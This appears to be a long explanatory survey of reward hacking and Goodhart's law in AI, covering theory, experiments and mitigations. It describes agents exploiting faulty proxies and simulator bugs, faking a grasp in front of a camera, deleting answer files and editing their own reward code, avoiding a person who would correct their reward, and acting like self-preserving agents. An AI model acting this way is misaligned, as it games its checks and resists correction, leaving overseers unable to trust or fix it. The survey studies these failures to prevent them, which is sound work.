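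This result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose $\xi$ instead has the density $2/\big(\pi(1+x^2)^2\big)$. Its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, but it has *heavy tails*, so very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

| Score $M$ | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
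| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true value peaks at a score of around 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average of all options. It falls because a very high score most likely comes from an average option with a large error. A score of 10, for example, is about 18,000 times likelier to come from a true value of 0 and an error of 10 than from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, which is the likeliest combination when errors are normal. About one option in 4,500 scores above 10, so a manufacturer who tests several thousand settings could easily ship one of these and gain little over choosing at random.

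In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the correlation between $G$ and $M$ among the top fraction $\alpha$ of scores. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful. With normal variables, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative.

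For errors of that kind, they suggest that selecting a fraction of the options smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between goal and measure over all options. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting roughly the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough, but they show that a high correlation on ordinary data guarantees little about the extremes.

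So far the error has been independent of the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which large errors are most common among the worst options. The average error is zero at every level of true value, but the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Osei's rug example carries some of the same risk, because the sensor most overrates the policies that hide the most dirt.

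A simple precaution is to measure the top scorers a second time. If the errors are independent between tests, an option that first scored 10 should score about 5 on average in the second test with normal errors, and about 0.4 with the heavy-tailed error. But a second test with the same sensor will not reveal dirt under a rug, because the sensor makes the same error again.

### When a proxy is hackable

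Choosing from a list happens once, whereas a learning algorithm moves through a long series of policies that score higher and higher on the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such an improvement could make the policy worse. They call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

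$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Ties do not count, so a proxy may ignore some differences that people care about and still be unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. At worst, a robot that increases its proxy reward cleans one more rewarded room but stops cleaning the kitchen, which leaves the owner no worse off.

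The proxy was safe when the robot either always or never cleaned each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Policy A always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Like Abel and colleagues' test, the proof treats a policy's return as a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. In the space of these frequencies, policies with equal return under a given reward function lie on a flat surface. If two reward functions rank policies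 differently, their surfaces cross, unless one ranking reverses the other. Next to any crossing point is a wedge-shaped region where return is higher on one reward and lower on the other than at the point itself. If the set of policies has any volume around that point, some policies fall in this region.

Restricting the policies to those near the proxy's optimum, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not prevent hacking, because both sets still have volume. A finite set of policies has gaps, so it may contain no pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. For any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They construct it by gradually changing the true reward until some pair of policies it ranked differently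 becomes tied. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set. But reinforcement learning usually trains neural networks that output probabilities over actions, so the theorem for sets with volume is more relevant to them.

The theorem establishes whether a bad pair of policies exists, but not how bad the pair is or whether an algorithm would ever find it. A proxy that undervalues the kitchen by 1% is hackable. So is a dishwashing reward, because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues, who give the dishwashing example, accept that their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that even a careful simplification of the true reward can't be assumed safe however hard it is optimised. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation.

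### A geometric account and a stopping rule

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same geometry to study when optimisation starts to do harm. In the space of frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle $\theta$ between them, after removing any part of each reward that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically.

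In a simplified two-dimensional version, a robot spends a share $x$ of its time cleaning the kitchen and a share $y$ cleaning the hall, with $x + y \le 1$. The owner values $2x + 3y$, but the proxy is $3x + 2y$, so the angle between the two rewards is about 23 degrees. The robot starts with both shares small and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Kitchen $x$ | Hall $y$ | Proxy | True value |
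|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No spare time left | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| Proxy optimum | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

While the robot has spare time, it increases both kinds of cleaning, and the proxy and the true value rise together. Once it has no spare time, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from the hall, which the owner values more. True reward can therefore rise steadily and then start to fall at a boundary. Later boundaries are riskier than early ones because each change of direction turns the path further from the direction of the proxy.

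The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. A true reward up to $\theta$ away from the proxy could fall during this step if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The designer can observe $\cos\varphi$, because it is the proxy gained per unit of distance divided by the length of the proxy vector $R_1$. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

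$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta\, \lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the vector of frequencies for $\pi_i$. In the example, the proxy rises by 3.6 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, and the threshold is 1.39, so the robot stops with a true value of 2.42. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.) If the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout training, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

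Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such a downturn is in small grids, trees and random decision processes. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and formed ten proxies by moving gradually from it to the other. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The downturn was therefore common in these settings, but the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards. A designer's proxy could be much closer to the true reward than most of these, or wrong in a way that random draws rarely produce. The other four fifths of cases may also include failures, since true reward can barely rise without ever falling.

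The stopping rule prevented every downturn but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses this much because it guards against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, and continuing would be better for most of them. For example, if the robot's owner had valued the kitchen more than the hall, moving time to the kitchen would have been an improvement. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

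To use the rule, a designer needs an upper bound on the angle $\theta$. If the bound is too low, the protection can fail completely, and if it is too high, training stops too soon. The designer also has to estimate how often a policy takes each action in each state, which is demanding for a large system. The method makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be very harmful and an expert can score enough behaviour to estimate $\theta$.

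### More capable agents on the same proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on reward hacking in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies put the wrong weights on the right considerations, some measured a different quantity from the intended one, and one measured the right kind of quantity over too small an area. The researchers trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the networks on the true reward.

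| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
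| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell abruptly. The clearest example is a motorway with a slip road, where the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. Average commuting time also rose, because the passengers on the slip road never arrived. Extrapolating the trend among smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

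Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first helped and then hurt. More capable agents sometimes do better, however. On the proxy that penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points.

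The proxy and true reward were positively correlated across attempts in most of the examples Pan and colleagues checked, including some in which the true reward fell, so a weak relationship between the two does not explain the failures. The only negative correlation was for average speed in the merging task.

Two of the five failures depend on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both average restrictions and intensive-care use low. This is a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public sees a crisis. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poor patient. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

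Pan and colleagues used networks that are very small by today's standards and chose the proxies by hand, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. Their lasting result is that a proxy that works for one agent may fail for a stronger one, with little warning from the trend among weaker agents. They also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller trusted network. On their measure, where guessing scores 50%, one detector ranged from 45% to 89% across five tasks, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

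### Quantilizers

A designer can also limit how unusual a search's result may be, instead of stopping the search early. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* for this purpose, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero base probability.

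A quantilizer chooses any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base does. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is a cost that the proxy leaves out, $D$ is the base distribution and $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

Suppose a human cleaner breaks a vase in one room out of a thousand, at a cost of 1, so the base cost is 0.001. With $q = 0.01$, the robot's expected cost is at most 0.1. It reaches this limit if every vase-breaking action is in the top 1% by the proxy, perhaps because the shortest route goes through the vase, since those actions then make up a tenth of the actions it chooses from. If vase-breaking is unrelated to the proxy score, the expected cost stays at 0.001. A maximiser has no comparable limit, because if the action with the highest proxy score breaks a vase, the maximiser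 will break one in every room.

A guarantee that accidents will rise at most a hundredfold is poor unless the base is already very safe. Taylor also proved that, in a certain sense, no strategy with the same guarantee does better on the proxy, so the designer can trade performance for safety only by changing $q$.

The guarantee also requires that the omitted part of the objective cannot be hugely positive. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this condition. If people's actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, these may cancel on average, but the top 1% of actions by the proxy may contain only the harms. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guaranteed minimum. When only the harms have a limit, either imitating or maximising gives the best guarantee,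 depending on the values involved.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Two successive choices with $q = 0.01$ can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a robot makes thousands of choices a day. The designer can instead apply the quantilizer once to whole policies, but there are far more policies to rank than actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions in finite environments, with a polynomial-time algorithm.

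Carey tested quantilizers on three games with altered rewards, using human demonstrations as the base. In each game, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy. In pinball, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat this agent on the true reward in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did slightly worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey's networks only approximated a quantilizer, which may partly explain the weaker results against imitation. A writer at the research group Forethought, replying to a reader's comment on its newsletter, described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

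### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A more common approach lets the agent optimise the proxy but charges it for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, one that people already consider acceptable:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

Developers who train language models on learned rewards usually use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* for $D$. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for the output and the reference policy's. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the output's proxy reward. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore means harder optimisation. The factor grows with any spurious part of the reward as well as the true part.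 *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which training on a reward that looks predictive lowers the share of outputs that people accept.

The KL penalty has the same weakness as selection on noise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can produce arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the reference policy. Suppose the proxy overrates one useless output by 10,000 points, and the reference policy produces that output once in a million times. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 100, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could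 differ, but the reward models they tested had errors consistent with light tails, so this may not be a problem for those models.

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a stronger penalty from their definition of a reasonable proxy, which must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. Unlike hackability, this definition excludes harmless reversals between two good policies.

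To see where their guarantee comes from, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most this standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference's, and it grows much faster than KL when the new policy does rare things often. It follows that

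$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a policy that gains 1.5 on the proxy at a $\chi^2$ of 1 gains at least 1.1 in true reward. If it needed a $\chi^2$ of 9 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee any improvement. In the example of the overrated output, $\chi^2$ is about 100. If the proxy's other variation is small, the error gives the proxy a standard deviation of about 10. The penalty in the original units is then about 100, which cancels the whole gain.

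The bound can also help a designer choose $q$. For a single choice, a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction $q$ has a $\chi^2$ of $1/q - 1$. If proxy scores are normal and $r = 0.8$, keeping the top half guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations, and keeping the top quarter guarantees 0.29. Keeping the top tenth guarantees no gain, although it may still produce one.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only its choices in each state. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ greatly over longer tasks. For example, giving a patient slightly less insulin every five minutes changes each choice only a little, but it can push their glucose far outside the healthy range. This difference may partly explain why Pan and colleagues' detectors, which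 compared choices, did badly on some tasks.

The results below are true rewards, where higher is better. The last column shows results for agents trained on the true reward. In the tomato-watering grid, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on choices | $\chi^2$ on states and actions | True reward |
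|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty, agents achieved about 85% of the available improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the COVID task, perhaps because the best policies there are very unlike the reference. The penalties differed little in a test on a language model, where the reference scored 16.37, the KL penalty 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94.

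A penalty of this kind is limited by its reference policy. If the reference never takes some action, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does, so the agent cannot discover a method that uses that action. The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set, because the theorem's formula for it depends on $r$, which the designer can estimate only by measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues, like Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, chose the weight for each method by the true reward it produced, so the table probably shows more improvement than a designer without access to the true reward could expect.

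## Protecting the simulator, the sensors and the reward signal

A robot that earns a point for every step with a clean floor has a sensible objective, but its learning algorithm receives only the reward as a number. Something happens in the world or in a simulation of it, a sensor records it, a program turns the record into a reward, and the learner adjusts the policy to collect more. A fault at any of these stages can raise the reward while the floor stays dirty.

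| Stage | When it works | A fault that pays |
|---|---|---|
| World or simulator | Vacuuming removes dust | Simulated dust drops through the floor when the robot spins fast enough |
| Sensor | The camera shows the floor | The robot parks with its camera against a white wall |
| Reward calculation | The program counts clean patches | The program scores an unreadable image as a clean floor |
| Learner | The algorithm receives the program's output | The robot overwrites that output in memory |

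The learner compares policies only by the number that arrives, so it reinforces these faults just as it reinforces cleaning.

### Faults in the simulator

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. When Sims scored creatures on swimming, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 such stories, trace this to the simulator's arithmetic. It used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a part swinging freely on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

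$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is the rate of swing in radians per second. The correct factor is 1. At 100 steps a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings ten times a second gains 39%, so fast movement produces free energy. In Sims's jumping trials, creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

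A later simulator of soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the force that pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, added damping and changed how the program set its time steps.

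In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress. If the braking force was too large for the computer to store, the stored value rolled over to zero, so the most violent braking could score as perfectly gentle. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

If a behaviour would still score well in an exact simulator, that points to a fault in the objective rather than the simulator. Sims scored his first land creatures on average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall towers that fell over. Better physics would not have helped, because real towers fall too. Sims instead let each creature settle before scoring began.

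In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between flawed objectives and flawed environments, but some of their cases could be classed as either. In a test based on the game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to raise their reward. The researchers fixed the environment by changing the boundary, but they could have changed the objective instead by penalising agents for crossing it.

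A simulator that is itself a neural network is harder to repair than hand-written code, where a programmer can patch a known bug. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play Doom inside a network's predictions of the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. This policy fails in the real game because it relies on wrong predictions, which the network makes in situations unlike the data it was trained on.

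### Faults in the sensor

Training on real hardware removes the simulator, but someone still has to measure the result. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal it picked up was stable for that long.

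People can also be part of the sensor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one of their tasks, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had one camera view, which showed the direction of the hand but not its distance. They knew what a grasp was and judged honestly, so a better definition of grasping would not have helped. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

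Trial and error is enough to explain this robot's behavior, without assuming that it meant to deceive. Some hand positions happened to look like grasps, evaluators preferred the clips that showed them, and training made those positions more common.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered the extreme case of an agent that can rewrite everything it observes. Their *delusion box* is a program, chosen by the agent, that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. They compared four idealised agents:

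| What the agent maximises | Does it use the box? | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Reaching a goal defined by observations | Yes | Writes the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Correct predictions of its next input | Yes | Makes its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently | Avoids it, because invented inputs carry no news of the world |

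For the first agent, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 and 91% if it earns 0.9, so doing better at the task delays the switch but does not prevent it.

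Ring and Orseau then let the environment modify the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it keeps its perfect reward as long as its code stays the same. These agents have more computing power than any real machine could have, so the result shows an incentive but doesn't forecast how real machines will behave.

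### A reward that may be false

Suppose a designer tells the agent that some of its rewards may be wrong and asks it to maximise the true reward anyway. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied whether this can work. They add a *corruption function* $C$ to the usual decision process. If $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, the agent observes

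$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged.

Their first result is that without some assumption about $C$, the agent cannot learn the true reward. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it cleans the floor. In world A the shower reading is false and showering is worth 0. In world B the floor reading is false and cleaning is worth only 0.2. The robot observes exactly the same rewards in both. Over 100 steps, it earns the following true rewards:

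| Policy | World A | World B | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Always clean | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Half and half | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Each true reward in world B is 1 minus the one in world A, so every row adds up to 100 and a gain in one world is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to prove that every policy's worst-case shortfall, or *regret*, is at least half that of the worst policy.

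This is unsurprising if any corruption is possible, since the readings then carry no information. The second result is more troubling because it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely and stay where it likes, and that many states have high true reward. Even with as few as two corrupt states, an agent can lose nearly all the available reward. With 100 states open to corruption, the worst-case average regret approaches 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and, for almost any starting beliefs, for one that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. After exploring, the second agent settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, but there is a possible world with the same readings in which that state is the worst.

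An ordinary agent learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that showering is worthless. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the reward readings are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, if the agent gets this same pair of readings in both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

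In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided that it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, most of the readings are guaranteed to be right. Feedback of this kind can come from watching a person act, from stories, or from a supervisor who carefully evaluates selected situations.

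The guarantee applies when the fault depends on where the agent is. If a supervisor wrongly believes that a rug-covered floor is clean, the robot will receive the same wrong information in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward tampering* means raising the reward by changing the process that computes or reports it. A robot that finds a sensor already broken has not tampered with it. People also call reward tampering *wireheading*, especially when the agent takes direct control of the reward. The name comes from experiments in 1954 in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the problem in two. An agent can change the reward function, for instance by editing the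 program that counts clean patches, or it can feed the program false information, for instance by taping a picture of a clean floor over the camera.

The first kind does not require an agent that understands what it is doing. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary system for repairing software, which scored each candidate program by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the answer files, after which it and every other program in its generation received perfect scores. Language models have also edited their own reward code, though Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports this in only 45 of 32,768 trials of an artificial test.

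For agents that plan ahead, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007: the agent should evaluate every plan with the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the predicted state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward program at that time. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises the first sum below, and the modified agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

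Suppose today's program gives 1 point per step for a clean floor. The robot can either clean the floor or rewrite the program so that it always gives 100. Over the ten steps that follow, the two plans score as follows:

| Plan | Scored by the program in place at the time | Scored by today's program |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the program and leave the dirt | 1,000 | 0 |

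Today's program gives nothing for a dirty floor, so the modified robot has no reason to rewrite it.

This can create a different problem, because the current reward function may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. A person will correct the reward if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to their maximum and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the person and keep collecting rocks, which is the resistance to correction that Russell fears.

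The agent loses that incentive if it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, even when this is false. It then neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so a designer has to decide whether that protection matters more than being able to correct the agent. I think correction should usually take priority, since a first attempt at a reward function is seldom right.

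The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to persuade others that it will cooperate. The method also doesn't help with a blind search like the one that deleted the answer files, because such a search doesn't evaluate plans. The designer has to keep the files out of the search's reach. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold against increasingly capable agents, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper.

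Evaluating plans with the current reward function doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with that function's inputs. If the function rewards images of a clean floor, it will approve a plan to tape a picture of one over the camera lens. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot can predict that the dirt will still be there after it covers its camera, so it scores the plan at zero.

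This works only if the agent has an accurate model of the world and its observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts the need for accuracy but argues that agents with bad models have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The reward program must also read the beliefs correctly. If the agent stores "90% likely clean" as (0.9, 0.1) and an update reverses the order, the unchanged program will reward dirt instead of cleanliness.

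The precaution of separating the reward camera from the robot's own camera has a drawback. A robot that uses one camera for both steering and reward will bump into furniture if it covers the lens, so it has some incentive to leave the lens uncovered. Separate cameras remove that incentive, because the robot can cover the reward camera and still see where it is going.

### When the signal comes from users

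Recommender systems, which choose the posts or films that each user sees, often take clicks as their reward. The user who supplies the reward signal is then also part of the world that the system acts on. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms that maximise long-term clicks will learn to make people more predictable in what they click. He adds that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. His citation for the first claim is a 2019 magazine article that he co-wrote, and Everitt and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis.

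The incentive arises even in a simple example. Suppose a user sees one recommendation a day and clicks on 60% of a varied selection. If the system shows only one kind of political video, the user clicks on 40% of them for ten days, comes to like them, and then clicks on 90%.

| Days counted | Expected clicks, varied | Expected clicks, political videos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 18 | 22 |

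The political videos come out ahead after about 17 days. A system that maximises only the next click has no incentive to start showing them, though it might still change people's tastes by accident. The argument therefore holds only if the system optimises over weeks and users' tastes respond in the right way.

Simulations show that an algorithm can learn this strategy when both conditions hold. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to change the content preferences of simulated users, though on a much smaller scale than a real platform. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed training a model of users on past data to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. Their simulated tests suggest that this is feasible.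 Neither study shows how strongly real people respond, or that any deployed system has learned to exploit that response.

Field experiments show that users and recommenders form a feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign to promote social good. The platform was more engaging after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during it. This supports Russell's view that effects on users can outlast their cause, but the evidence points mainly to the recommender adapting to its users. Russell's claim is about users adapting to the recommender, and click data alone may not distinguish the two.

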